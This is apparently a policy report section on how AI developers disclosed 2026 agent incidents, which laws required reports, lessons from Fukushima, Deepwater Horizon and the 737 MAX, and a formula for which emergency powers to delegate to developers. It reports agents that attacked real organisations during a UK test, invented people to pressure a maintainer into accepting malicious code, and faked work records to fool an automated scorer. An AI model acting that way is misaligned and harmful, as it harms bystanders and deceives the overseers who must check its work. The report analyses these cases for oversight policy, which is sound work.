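### When the tester was a government body

The British government also had an incident, described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In an evaluation, the UK institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters switched off. In ten runs, agents took actions against real people and organizations without the institute's authorization. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into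 a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

The activity began on 25 July. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. That day the institute briefed authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Pinsent Masons. It told GitHub, which hosts the software project, before publishing its account. It published the account on 4 August, a week after the discovery, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

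This is the best record of the year, but the comparison favours the institute because a government body can easily tell the government. The institute was also partly lucky that a general security alarm caught the activity, since it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It admits this, and that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Its claim that the episode was precisely the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover in a "controlled evaluation" is less convincing, because nobody had planned to test whether an agent would deceive a volunteer programmer.

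In its first account, the institute left open whether the model knew its targets were real. In October it reported that it had replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks.

| Incident | Time to detect | Time to tell those harmed, after detection | Time to tell a government, after detection | Completeness of the first public account |
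|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | 9 days; 11 from the first misuse of another service | Same day for Hugging Face; later for some others | No public date; Hugging Face told the FBI itself | Accepted responsibility; left out other services and the earlier warnings |
| Anthropic's three incidents, from April | About 3 months or more for the earliest | 3 days for two victims; longer for the third | No public date | Detailed, but missed a fourth incident and judged the models more kindly than Anthropic later did |
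| Anthropic's fourth incident, January | About 7 months | No public date | No public date | Missing from the July account; disclosed by September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, July | About 2 months, including the time to tell the police | Included in the 2 months | Included in the 2 months; the police were the victim | Disclosed on 9 October with other cases |
| UK AISI's test, July | Up to 3 days | Within a week for GitHub | Same day | Published with a technical report; left open whether the model knew its targets were real |

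Both companies were weakest at detection. OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of making the connection, and Anthropic reached most of its victims within three days, but both had taken much longer to discover what their models had done. An emergency plan that relies on a developer for the first warning will fail if the developer finds out after the victim does. The gaps in the public record of when governments were told are almost as troubling. Officials may well have heard sooner than the public knows, but outsiders can't check.

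### Which laws required a report

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that state law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. California's SB 53, whose reporting duty OpenAI had tried to soften, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share a four-category definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of the categories require actual harm, starting with bodily injury, and the break-in caused no such harm.

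The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it, and must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought it was uncertain whether each of these conditions was met. Nobody outside OpenAI knew then whether the agents had tried to hide what they did.

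METR's August findings strengthen the case that OpenAI had a duty to report. Agents had researched how to alter the records of their own work, and about 7% of the records that METR examined contained successful fakes, all of them small. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which a regulator could plausibly treat as part of OpenAI's monitoring. It remains hard to prove that the incident increased catastrophic risk, although OpenAI called it a "warning shot". A company acting in good faith could have decided in July that it had no duty to report to California. If the duty did apply, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on about 4 August.

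New York's act, with its 72-hour reporting deadline, was not due to take effect until January 2027. Anthropic's incidents probably fell outside California's definition too, since they injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four break-ins. Britain had no general duty to report AI incidents.

European law may have required more. Under the AI Act, developers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and the code of practice gives signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. OpenAI's deadline would have been about 25 July. OpenAI could argue that the Act did not cover the model that did most of the damage, because it was an internal prototype. That argument would be harder to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale and accounted for about 5% of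 the agents involved. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August. It keeps such reports confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

Even a mandatory report might have added little. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require not much more than a date and a short summary, and OpenAI's voluntary announcement contained more than that. In September, the news site Common Dreams reported that the two lawyers were calling for a federal agency to investigate AI companies.

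### California's lawsuit

State governments also used older powers. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios. On 16 November California sued, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

OpenAI had already published the main points of its answer in August. Its technical report described the break-in as an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The company also said that the incident had not affected its customers' data, and that a monitoring system it used in its commercial products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.

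That last point could help California as much as OpenAI, because the company had a system that might have caught the attack but was not using it in the tests. The alerts of June and July also make it harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen trouble. Its best reply is probably that nobody had seen hundreds of agents cooperate in an attack before, and that staff had treated the earlier activity as a problem inside the company's own network. No court has yet ruled on these arguments.

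California objects mainly to OpenAI's safeguards, not its disclosure, so the state is not punishing the company for reporting the incident. But much of the public evidence about the missed alerts comes from OpenAI's own report, so another company's lawyers may advise it to publish a shorter report after the next incident.

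## Working out how far past conduct predicts conduct in an emergency

An official who has read a developer's record still has to decide how much each part should change their expectations. A late safety report, a subpoena to a critic and a slow response to a break-in all count against a company, but not equally. The official can use probability theory to weigh them roughly, and can get some idea of whether the weights are sensible from industries with longer histories than AI.

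### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio compares how often a fact would turn up under one explanation with how often it would turn up under another. Suppose developers are either prompt reporters, which would tell the government about an emergency within hours, or slow reporters, which would not. If both kinds miss publication deadlines equally often, a missed deadline doesn't help an official tell which kind a company is. If slow reporters miss them twice as often, the ratio is two to one, and a missed deadline is modest evidence that the company is a slow reporter.

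The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. An official is 70% confident that a developer would report promptly in an emergency. The developer then misses a promise to publish a safety report, as would 40% of prompt reporters and 70% of slow ones. Out of 100 developers, 70 are prompt and 28 of those miss the promise. The other 30 are slow, and 21 of them miss it. Of the 49 that miss it, 28 are prompt, so the official's confidence should fall to about 57%.

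Now suppose the developer had instead reported a real incident late, which 10% of prompt reporters and 50% of slow ones would do. By the same calculation, seven of the 22 companies with a late report would be prompt reporters, or about 32%.

| What the official learns | Prompt reporters that fit (of 70) | Slow reporters that fit (of 30) | Chance that the developer is prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| It missed a publication promise | 28 | 21 | 57% |
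| It reported a real incident late | 7 | 15 | 32% |
| It kept a publication promise | 42 | 9 | 82% |
| It reported a real incident promptly | 63 | 15 | 81% |

The late report counts against a company nearly three times as much as the missed promise, because prompt reporters are so rarely late. But on these numbers, a prompt report in one incident is no more reassuring than a kept publication promise, since half the slow companies would also report promptly on any given occasion.

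Evidence of past conduct deserves the most weight when it comes from a situation like the one the official is worried about, with the same people making decisions under similar pressure. Safety reports are weaker evidence because the staff who write them are usually not the ones who would call the government in an emergency.

Two mistakes are easy to make with this method. The first is to count one fact several times. Three missed promises, if independent, would lower the estimate slightly more than one late incident report would, but if a single understaffed office missed all three, they are closer to one piece of evidence. The second is to ignore the starting estimate. After the same late report, an official who began at 90% would still be at 64%, while one who began at 50% would fall to 17%. Developers and their critics often accept the same facts, so some of their disagreement probably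 comes from different starting estimates.

### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). On paper, the company's emergency plan closely resembled mission command. The plant's chief, Masao Yoshida, was to decide how to respond, and headquarters was to support him, according to *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, a chapter of the government inquiry's interim report.

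The plan broke down partly because officials could not find out what was happening. Staff at the nuclear regulator kept asking TEPCO's representatives for news, and the representatives kept phoning headquarters. Almost nobody at the regulator's emergency centre knew that headquarters had a live video link to the plant, and the regulator did not install terminals for it until 31 March. Many of the regulator's instructions were for things the plant had already done. The government was slow too. TEPCO reported at 16:45 that the situation met the legal definition of a nuclear emergency, but Prime Minister Naoto Kan did not declare one until 19:03, after breaking off to meet other party leaders.

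Kan lost faith in the company and flew to the plant the next morning to question Yoshida himself. That evening Yoshida's crew began pumping seawater into a reactor, which would ruin it but might stop it from melting further. TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance* gives the sequence. The industry minister had ordered the pumping by 18:05, and it began at about 19:04. About 20 minutes later, TEPCO's liaison in the prime minister's office called to say that the office had not approved it yet, and headquarters decided to suspend it. Yoshida thought that cooling the reactor mattered more than anything else, so he kept pumping and let headquarters believe that he had stopped.

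Scientific American's *Chaos among Officials Bedeviled Japan During 2011 Tsunami Disaster* credits the seawater with eventually containing the accident. But Yoshida's disobedience is an awkward model for delegation, because although he had the skill to make the right decision, he also left his superiors, and through them the government, misinformed about the reactor. TEPCO's timeline also mentions no government order to stop the injection. Headquarters was guessing at what Kan wanted, and guessed wrong about a measure one of his ministers had already ordered.

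The distrust led to a confrontation on 15 March. Kan believed that TEPCO meant to abandon the plant, so he summoned its president, Masataka Shimizu, and refused to allow a withdrawal. He then went to TEPCO's headquarters and set up a joint command there, which had no legal authority. In *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), the National Diet of Japan's commission doubted that TEPCO ever planned a full withdrawal, because the company's evacuation plan kept an emergency crew on site. Kan had misunderstood, but the commission traced the confusion mainly to TEPCO's habit of deferring to and relying on the government, which kept the company from saying clearly what was happening at the plant.

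The parliamentary commission called the joint command "unfathomable". That seems harsh, since the joint command put officials in the building where the information was arriving, which four days of phone calls had not done. *Lessons From Fukushima* lists four major inquiries, including one launched by Kan's cabinet and one by TEPCO. The parliamentary commission had less reason than those two to protect anyone, so its criticism of both sides carries more weight.

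TEPCO's earlier conduct would have predicted some of this. The commission found that the company had known since 2006 that a tsunami could black out the plant. It had lobbied against new safety rules and moved its own deadline for an earthquake safety review from June 2009 to January 2016 without asking anyone. The wider industry habitually covered up small accidents. An assessor who knew all this in 2010 would have correctly expected poor preparation and grudging, incomplete information.

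But the record would not have predicted what Yoshida did. He ran TEPCO's nuclear asset management department in 2008, when the company put off building stronger tsunami defences, yet he later risked his career to keep a reactor cool. A company's record seems to be a better guide to how well it prepares and how its headquarters will act than to what one experienced engineer will do in immediate danger.

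### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

An explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig on 20 April 2010 killed 11 people and left a BP well leaking into the Gulf of Mexico. The well had released more than 200 million gallons of oil by the time BP and the government gained control of the flow on 15 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*. Under American law, the company responsible for a spill carries out much of the response under federal direction. Officials therefore relied on BP's equipment and engineers, and at first on its figures.

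*The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a staff draft from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, traces how the official estimate of the leak grew through June. The August figures are the government's final ones.

| Date in 2010 | Official estimate (barrels a day) | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Up to 1,000 | Apparently BP, with no supporting documents |
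| 28 April | 5,000 | A one-page note by a government scientist |
| 27 May | 12,000 to 25,000 | A new federal flow-rate group; these were minimum estimates |
| 10 June | 20,000 to 40,000 | The same group |
| 15 June | 35,000 to 60,000 | Video, sonar and a pressure sensor that officials had BP install |
| 2 August | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 | Pressure readings from the new cap on the well |

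BP's own documents contained much higher flow estimates than the public heard in the first month. One gave an expected flow of 5,000 to 40,000 barrels a day and a theoretical maximum of 60,000. BP gave Congress the maximum in a briefing on 4 May. Nine days later it told National Public Radio that nobody could estimate the flow accurately. Three outside scientists had already done so, within a day of seeing 30 seconds of video. In 2012 BP pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over its flow estimates, although a jury later acquitted the executive prosecutors had charged.

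The government was partly responsible for the error. The figure of 5,000 came from the government, and its author had meant it as a warning that 1,000 was far too low. By 23 April, the Coast Guard had a worst-case estimate of 64,000 to 110,000 barrels a day. According to the commission's staff, the White House budget office refused to let government scientists publish their worst-case models. Responders insisted that they had always planned for the worst case, and the staff could not show otherwise. Still, the low figures reduced public trust in the government, and the staff thought they might also have hindered attempts to plug the well.

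Some of the uncertainty was also genuine. In *Review of flow rate estimates of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill*, McNutt, Camilli and colleagues (2012) calculated that just over two million barrels stayed in the deep sea, so anyone judging the leak from the surface slick would have missed much of it. Marcia McNutt had led the federal flow-rate group and was partly reviewing her own work, but the finding fits the way the estimates rose.

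Federal officials took more control as they learned how little they could check. At the end of April the government declared a spill of national significance, which allowed it to put Admiral Thad Allen in overall command. It created the flow-rate group on 19 May. On 13 June, a team under the energy secretary, Steven Chu, had BP place a pressure sensor above the leak, and two days later the top of the official range reached 60,000 barrels a day for the first time. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *U.S. Scientific Teams Refine Estimates of Oil Flow from BP's Well* describes how scientists refined the figure again by measuring the pressure as BP closed the new cap. The government took almost eight weeks to get a good measurement of how much oil was leaking, the main fact about the emergency. In a fast AI emergency, the equivalent fact might be how many machines an agent had reached, and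 eight weeks would be far too long to wait for it.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft as safe, has delegated some of that work to manufacturers' employees for more than 50 years. The manufacturers pay these employees, who represent the FAA. In 2013 the agency delegated to Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for a new airliner, the 737 MAX. By November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

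Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had known since 2012 that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test. The House committee that investigated the crashes found no evidence that any of them told the agency, and the rules did not require them to.

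Pressure from the company may help explain their silence. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A developer's safety staff would be in a similar position if a government let them decide whether to report an incident.

The most useful evidence for an assessor dates from before the crashes. By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, some of them for telling the agency late about known problems. Boeing settled for $12 million and promised to improve. This is the kind of evidence ranked most damaging in the illustrative example, yet within a year of the settlement taking effect, Boeing was doing most of the certification work on its new aircraft. It then delivered planes in 2017 and 2018 knowing that a warning light for disagreeing sensors did not work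 on most of them, and again kept a known problem from the FAA.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report with the benefit of hindsight. They concede that American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers did much of their own certification. Delegation can clearly work, but the FAA made the mistake of delegating so much to a company with a recent record of reporting problems to its regulator late.

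### Peer oversight in the nuclear and chemical industries

A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of that year, American nuclear companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Its teams, which include engineers borrowed from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. The grades are not public, but the companies' chief executives hear them in front of their peers, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums.

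In 2010 James Ellis, INPO's president, told the commission on the Gulf oil spill that the typical American nuclear plant had gone from seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. Ellis had an interest in giving INPO the credit, and federal regulators had also become stricter after 1979. But the improvement was so large that the inspections probably did at least some good.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explains why American nuclear power companies cooperated on safety after Three Mile Island. They were hostages in the sense that an accident at the worst plant could close all the others, so each company had a reason to care how the rest behaved. Most of them also sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. The industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), also had the support of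 a regulator with the power to close plants. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its management was failing, and the company's top executives left.

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed the damage in time. Still, the Japanese parliamentary commission recommended that Japan's nuclear operators monitor one another too.

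The chemical industry tried a seemingly similar approach, with worse results. After a leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the main American trade association made its members adopt a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. For years nobody from outside checked whether they followed it, and members had little reason to fear expulsion. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies using federal data on toxic releases. Members improved more slowly than non-members, and dirtier companies were more likely to join.

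The study measured routine pollution rather than emergencies, and factories reported their own releases. But it compared companies that joined a voluntary code with companies that did not, which inquiries into a single disaster cannot do. If poor performers are at least as likely to join such a code as good ones, joining is no evidence of good conduct. An assessor should therefore give a developer little credit for signing the Joint Commitment. Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher than other companies on the White House promises of 2023, but perhaps only because large, well-staffed developers both join associations and publish more documents.

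Frontier developers resemble the nuclear companies in that a catastrophe caused by one of them would probably bring strict regulation for all. In other ways they are more like the chemical companies, because they compete for the same customers, guard their methods, and have no American regulator that can close one of them the way the nuclear regulator closed Peach Bottom.

### The case against prediction

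Some people would argue that past conduct is a poor guide to conduct in an emergency, because an emergency changes what everybody wants. A developer whose agents are attacking hospitals has strong reason to stop them, whatever it thought of last year's safety bill. Two events in 2026 give this view some support. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it identified them, and Anthropic switched off two models within five hours of an order it considered wrong.

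Past conduct is most useful for predicting the decisions in an emergency on which a developer's interests differ from the government's. In the Gulf oil spill, BP wanted the leak to stop as badly as anyone did. But American law sets fines for a spill partly by the barrel, so BP had a reason to prefer a low estimate of the flow. A developer might likewise work all night to contain its agents and still be slow to say how many victims there were, or reluctant to cut off paying customers as a precaution.

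A second objection comes from research on temporary teams. Meyerson, Weick and Kramer (1996), in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, describe how film crews and similar groups of near-strangers work together well from the first day. The members have no time to learn about one another, so they trust each other's roles and professional training. Government testers and a company's engineers might do the same even while their employers are suing each other, much as Anthropic's engineers and government specialists worked through the repairs to Fable 5 in June 2026.

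Swift trust, however, depends on everyone knowing who does what, and at Fukushima roles soon became unclear. Kan questioned the plant's chief in person, headquarters passed on what it took to be Kan's wishes, and some of his advisers did not understand reactors. Pilots can rely on strangers in the cockpit because they all hold the same licence and have practised the same drills, but AI security has no equivalent yet. Swift trust among specialists also has little effect on decisions made above them. The specialists who examined Anthropic's repairs had not decided to shut the models down and could not decide when to restore them.

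The shortage of cases is a more serious problem. The AI incidents of 2026 are few and fell well short of an emergency. With so few cases, a developer's good record may reflect luck rather than character. In the illustrative example, a slow reporter has one chance in eight of reporting three incidents in a row on time. The older disasters have a different bias. Fukushima, Deepwater Horizon and the 737 MAX are well documented because they went badly, and investigators who look back from a disaster nearly always find warnings. Companies that had poor records but behaved well in an emergency are underrepresented because nobody holds inquiries into them.

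This is a good reason for an official to hold any estimate loosely and give a range, such as 30% to 60%, instead of 45%. It doesn't justify ignoring the record and assuming the best, which is also a prediction, but one made with less information. Smaller events can add to the evidence, since developers deal with outages, stolen passwords and reports of jailbreaks all the time. How quickly a company answers an outside researcher who reports a serious flaw on a Saturday is some evidence of how it would answer a government, and an assessor could collect dozens of such cases in a year.

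Finally, leaders change, and a company's record under one leader might not predict much about its conduct under the next. OpenAI had three chief executives in five days in 2023. This objection is strongest for evidence about individuals, such as a founder's political donations or personal promises.

An organization's habits seem to outlast its people, though. Boeing's 2015 settlement partly concerned tools and debris left inside aircraft. In 2019 the US Air Force twice stopped accepting Boeing's tanker planes because of debris, and in early 2020 inspectors found debris in the fuel tanks of dozens of undelivered 737 MAXs. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, reviewing Japan's progress ten years later, describes a "normal pattern" in which organizations learn from an accident and then go back to their old ways. INPO, which has kept sending inspectors for more than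 four decades, is the main exception among these cases. When a developer gets a new chief executive, an assessor can check whether the on-call staff, the rules for reporting incidents and the person who enforces them have changed as well. If they have not, the developer's earlier record is still a good guide to how it would act in an emergency.

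## Deciding which emergency powers to leave with developers

An estimate of a developer's reliability is only useful when compared with what would happen if the company had to wait for permission. Waiting does damage, and the officials may make the wrong decision too.

### When delegating beats waiting

Let *t* be the chance that the developer, acting alone, does what the public interest requires. Officials can estimate *t* from the developer's record. Let *e* be the chance that the government decides wrongly, *D* the damage done while the developer waits for the government's answer, and *H* the harm from a wrong decision by either.

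If the developer acts alone, the expected loss is (1 − *t*) × *H*. If it has to ask first, the public loses *D* for certain and a further *e* × *H* on average. Delegating is better when

(1 − *t*) × *H* < *D* + *e* × *H*

Dividing both sides by *H* and rearranging gives

*t* > 1 − *e* − *D*/*H*

Suppose, for illustration, that a wrong decision does 100 units of harm, the government is wrong 15% of the time, and approval takes six hours while the damage grows by 2 units an hour. Then *D* is 12, and officials should delegate if they think the developer would decide correctly more than 73% of the time. If the damage grows by only 0.5 units an hour, *D* is 3 and the threshold rises to 82%.

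| Government's error rate | Threshold when waiting costs 2 units an hour | Threshold when waiting costs 0.5 units an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 15% | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.67 |

A less competent government lowers the threshold. In the bottom row, officials' judgment is so poor that a developer who is right only 60% of the time qualifies for delegated authority in a fast emergency. A government that could answer in one hour instead of six would raise the first threshold from 0.73 to 0.83, and staffing an emergency desk overnight probably costs less than most ways of improving officials' judgment.

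The formula treats every mistake as equally harmful, but companies and officials probably make different kinds of mistakes. A company may leave a profitable model running too long, while a nervous official may switch it off unnecessarily. If the company's typical mistake does 100 units of harm and the officials' only 20, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.73 to 0.85.

It also assumes that the government's mistakes don't depend on the company's. Officials who know only what the company tells them will be wrong whenever the company is wrong, so asking for permission incurs *D* and corrects nothing. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior who knows little about a proposal does best to rubber-stamp it, and this becomes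 more likely as the matter becomes more urgent. A law that requires approval in an emergency could therefore leave the company in control while the minister takes the blame.

Developers can also adapt to the rule officials choose. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a subordinate with a plan the boss would dislike might hold it back until there is little time to check it. A developer could report late for the same reason, so a late request deserves more suspicion than an early one. A developer that wants more freedom also has reason to prefer a small, understaffed testing body, because a less capable government lowers the threshold for leaving powers with developers.

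The formula measures only outcomes, so it leaves out legitimacy. Many people would object to a company making some of these decisions even if it made them well.

### Shared aims and better information

Political scientists' ally principle is a rule of thumb that a legislature or minister should delegate to whoever shares its aims most closely. According to Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) found in *Spatial Models of Delegation* that the principle holds when the possible delegates are fully informed, but not when they differ in capacity or lack information. Frontier developers differ in capacity, and in 2026 some did not know what their own agents were doing. A company with admirable aims but poor monitoring may therefore be a worse choice for emergency powers than a more commercial rival that notices a break-in within an hour.

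Jo adds that the principle can fail when the delegate is an organization whose members want different things. In this model, a subordinate makes a decision, and the boss can change it but loses something by doing so. The boss therefore lets small departures from their own preference stand. If a developer's product staff lean towards keeping models running, officials may do better if the chief executive is more cautious than they are, rather than in exact agreement with them. In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2009) find that the principle can also fail for small changes in bias, so there is little point in giving different powers to two developers with similar records.

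A boss with a better-informed subordinate whose interests differ can delegate the decision or ask for advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that delegating is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the boss's uncertainty. A biased subordinate shades the advice, and the boss may lose more from the missing information than from the subordinate's biased decisions. Keeping a veto usually leaves the boss worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme.

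Dessein's result concerns decisions with many possible settings, such as the size of a budget, but many emergency decisions are closer to yes or no. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) studies decisions of that kind and finds that the advantage of delegating disappears. If the boss has no independent information and the subordinate's bias is small, following the subordinate's advice gives the same result as delegating. If the bias is large, or the boss has some private information to combine with the advice, keeping the decision is better. None of these comparisons includes the harm from waiting, so for yes-or-no decisions a government that delegates mainly gains time.

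Marino's *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* (2007), however, shows that a veto can work better than delegation at any level of conflict if it deters the subordinate from making bad proposals, provided that bad proposals are common enough. If a developer expects inspectors to test its repair before a model goes back online, it has a reason to finish the repair before submitting it.

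A formal argument also supports deciding on each power separately. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves that letting an AI system make every possible decision for people requires almost perfect agreement on values. Letting it make a particular kind of decision can be rational despite considerable disagreement, if the system is accurate enough or can do things people can't. The paper compares this to paying a financial adviser whose fees one resents. Its model requires only an agent with its own beliefs and aims, so it fits a company reasonably well too. An official does not need to decide whether OpenAI or Google is trustworthy in general before letting it cut off its own AI agents.

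### Going through the decisions

The table applies the formula to the main emergency decisions, assuming a six-hour wait for approval and a government that is wrong 15% of the time. The costs are again invented, and a ministry would have to replace them with its own estimates.

| What the developer would do without asking | Cost of each hour's wait | Harm if it is the wrong thing to do | Trust needed |
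|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off agents inside the company | 2 | 10 | None |
| Warn victims and officials | 2 | 10 | None |
| Stop a training run | 1 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Withdraw a model from customers | 2 | 40 | 0.55 |
| Resume service | 0.5 | 100 | 0.82 |
| Release a new model or its weights | 0.5 | 500 | 0.84 |
| Stay silent, or hold back logs | 0 | 100 | 0.85 |

"None" means that the wait alone would do more damage than the worst mistake. The threshold is highest when waiting does no damage, and the developer then has to at least match the government's own success rate of 0.85.

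A company's security staff can cut off its agents in minutes and can usually restart them later. They don't currently need anyone's permission, so for a government, delegating this power mostly means promising not to punish a stop that turns out to be unnecessary. But a company might not use the power. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had the authority to halt the hacking test but advised that there was no need.

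Officials should therefore also be able to order a stop, and this power doesn't conflict with the developer's. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that controllers ask every station in turn before a rocket launch, and one "no-go" holds the launch. Suppose a developer would stop a dangerous system 60% of the time and officials would stop it 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least one of them would stop it 94% of the time. The drawback is more false alarms. If each would needlessly stop a safe system 10% of the time, at least one of them would stop it 19% of the time.

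Developers should warn victims and officials without asking anyone's permission, because a late warning can leave a hospital's network open to attack, while a false alarm wastes some people's time. A public announcement needs more thought, because it may reveal the weakness to other attackers.

Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a company that pauses a training run mainly loses computing time. It bears that loss alone while its competitors carry on, so it is much more likely to stop too late than too early.

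**Withdrawing a model** by mistake also harms customers, some of whom may depend on it for urgent work. By the table's numbers, the developer needs to be right a little more than half the time.

Aviation has the clearest practice for resuming service after a forced stop. Regulators have grounded planes on preliminary evidence and required proof of a repair before letting them fly again. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, before anyone had established the cause of the crashes, and lifted the order 20 months later. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, notes that each aircraft could fly again only after specified repairs, and that regulators treated the Boeing 787 the same way when its batteries failed in 2013. Neither order set a return date.

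Twenty months would be far too long to wait to restart an AI model that hospitals and businesses use every day, and under the formula, delay quickly weakens the case for government control. If a developer is right 60% of the time and each hour of delay does 0.5 units of harm, officials have 50 hours to decide before the public would have been better off letting the company restart on its own judgement. A government that wants to control restarts needs people who can check a repair within about two days, though they can take longer if a mistaken restart could be catastrophic.

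A developer might want to release a stronger model during an emergency to help defenders repair their systems. It can withdraw the model later only if it keeps the weights on its own servers, and no plausible emergency is so urgent that it should publish them without asking the government first.

**Staying silent and holding back logs.** A developer should tell the government about an emergency first and then ask whether to delay telling anyone else. Silence is sometimes justified, for instance when police are watching an attacker who doesn't know it, but the company also has its own reasons to keep quiet, and outsiders can't easily catch it doing so. It should preserve all its logs automatically and should not choose which of them investigators see, because the logs it would most like to hold back may show when it first knew about the emergency.

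### Why stopping needs less trust than resuming

Stops and restarts differ partly because a company can usually undo a stop, while a premature restart may let agents copy themselves to machines nobody can find. The company also loses money when it switches off a product and earns money when it switches the product back on, so a self-interested developer will make fewer needless stops than premature restarts. Dessein's condition fits this pattern well. In the first minutes, officials are very uncertain and the company has little to gain from a needless stop. By the time of a restart, officials have had time to learn and the conflict of interest has grown.

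Perez's data give the argument some support. Two language models from different companies separately coded incidents of AI harm from a public database, and nothing stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis. But the database covers harm done by AI systems, so it would probably not include a hospital that suffered because somebody switched a model off.

A needless shutdown can do serious harm. In July 2013 a freight train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. Each step looked safe, but the shutdown left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. An abrupt halt at a chemical plant can similarly cause the release it was meant to prevent.

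The harm may also reach people who had no part in the original danger. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court criticized the government for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. According to Perez, rigs left the Gulf and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Similarly, Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off users who posed no danger.

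So the table's figure for withdrawing a model may be far too low. If hospitals rely on the model and a mistaken withdrawal does 120 units of harm instead of 40, the threshold for withdrawing it rises from 0.55 to 0.75. The threshold for resuming is 0.82, so the gap between the two shrinks from 0.27 to 0.07. Much more of the gap remains for agents used inside the company, because few outsiders depend on them.

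A company in a dispute with a customer might even have a motive to cut off service needlessly and call it a precaution. Judge Lin doubted that the Pentagon really feared sabotage by Anthropic, but a military that depends on one supplier's model would be foolish to dismiss the possibility.

A government can keep most of the benefit by letting a developer withdraw a model for a few hours on its own authority and requiring approval for anything longer, because the harm from an outage usually grows with its length. American environmental law sets a somewhat similar limit on the government. Where a lawsuit is impracticable, the federal regulator can order a polluter to stop without first going to court, but the order lasts at most sixty days. The time allowed to a developer should roughly match the time officials need to decide. Even an outage that short may be too long for a few users, such as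 emergency dispatchers, and the developer should know who they are before it switches anything off.

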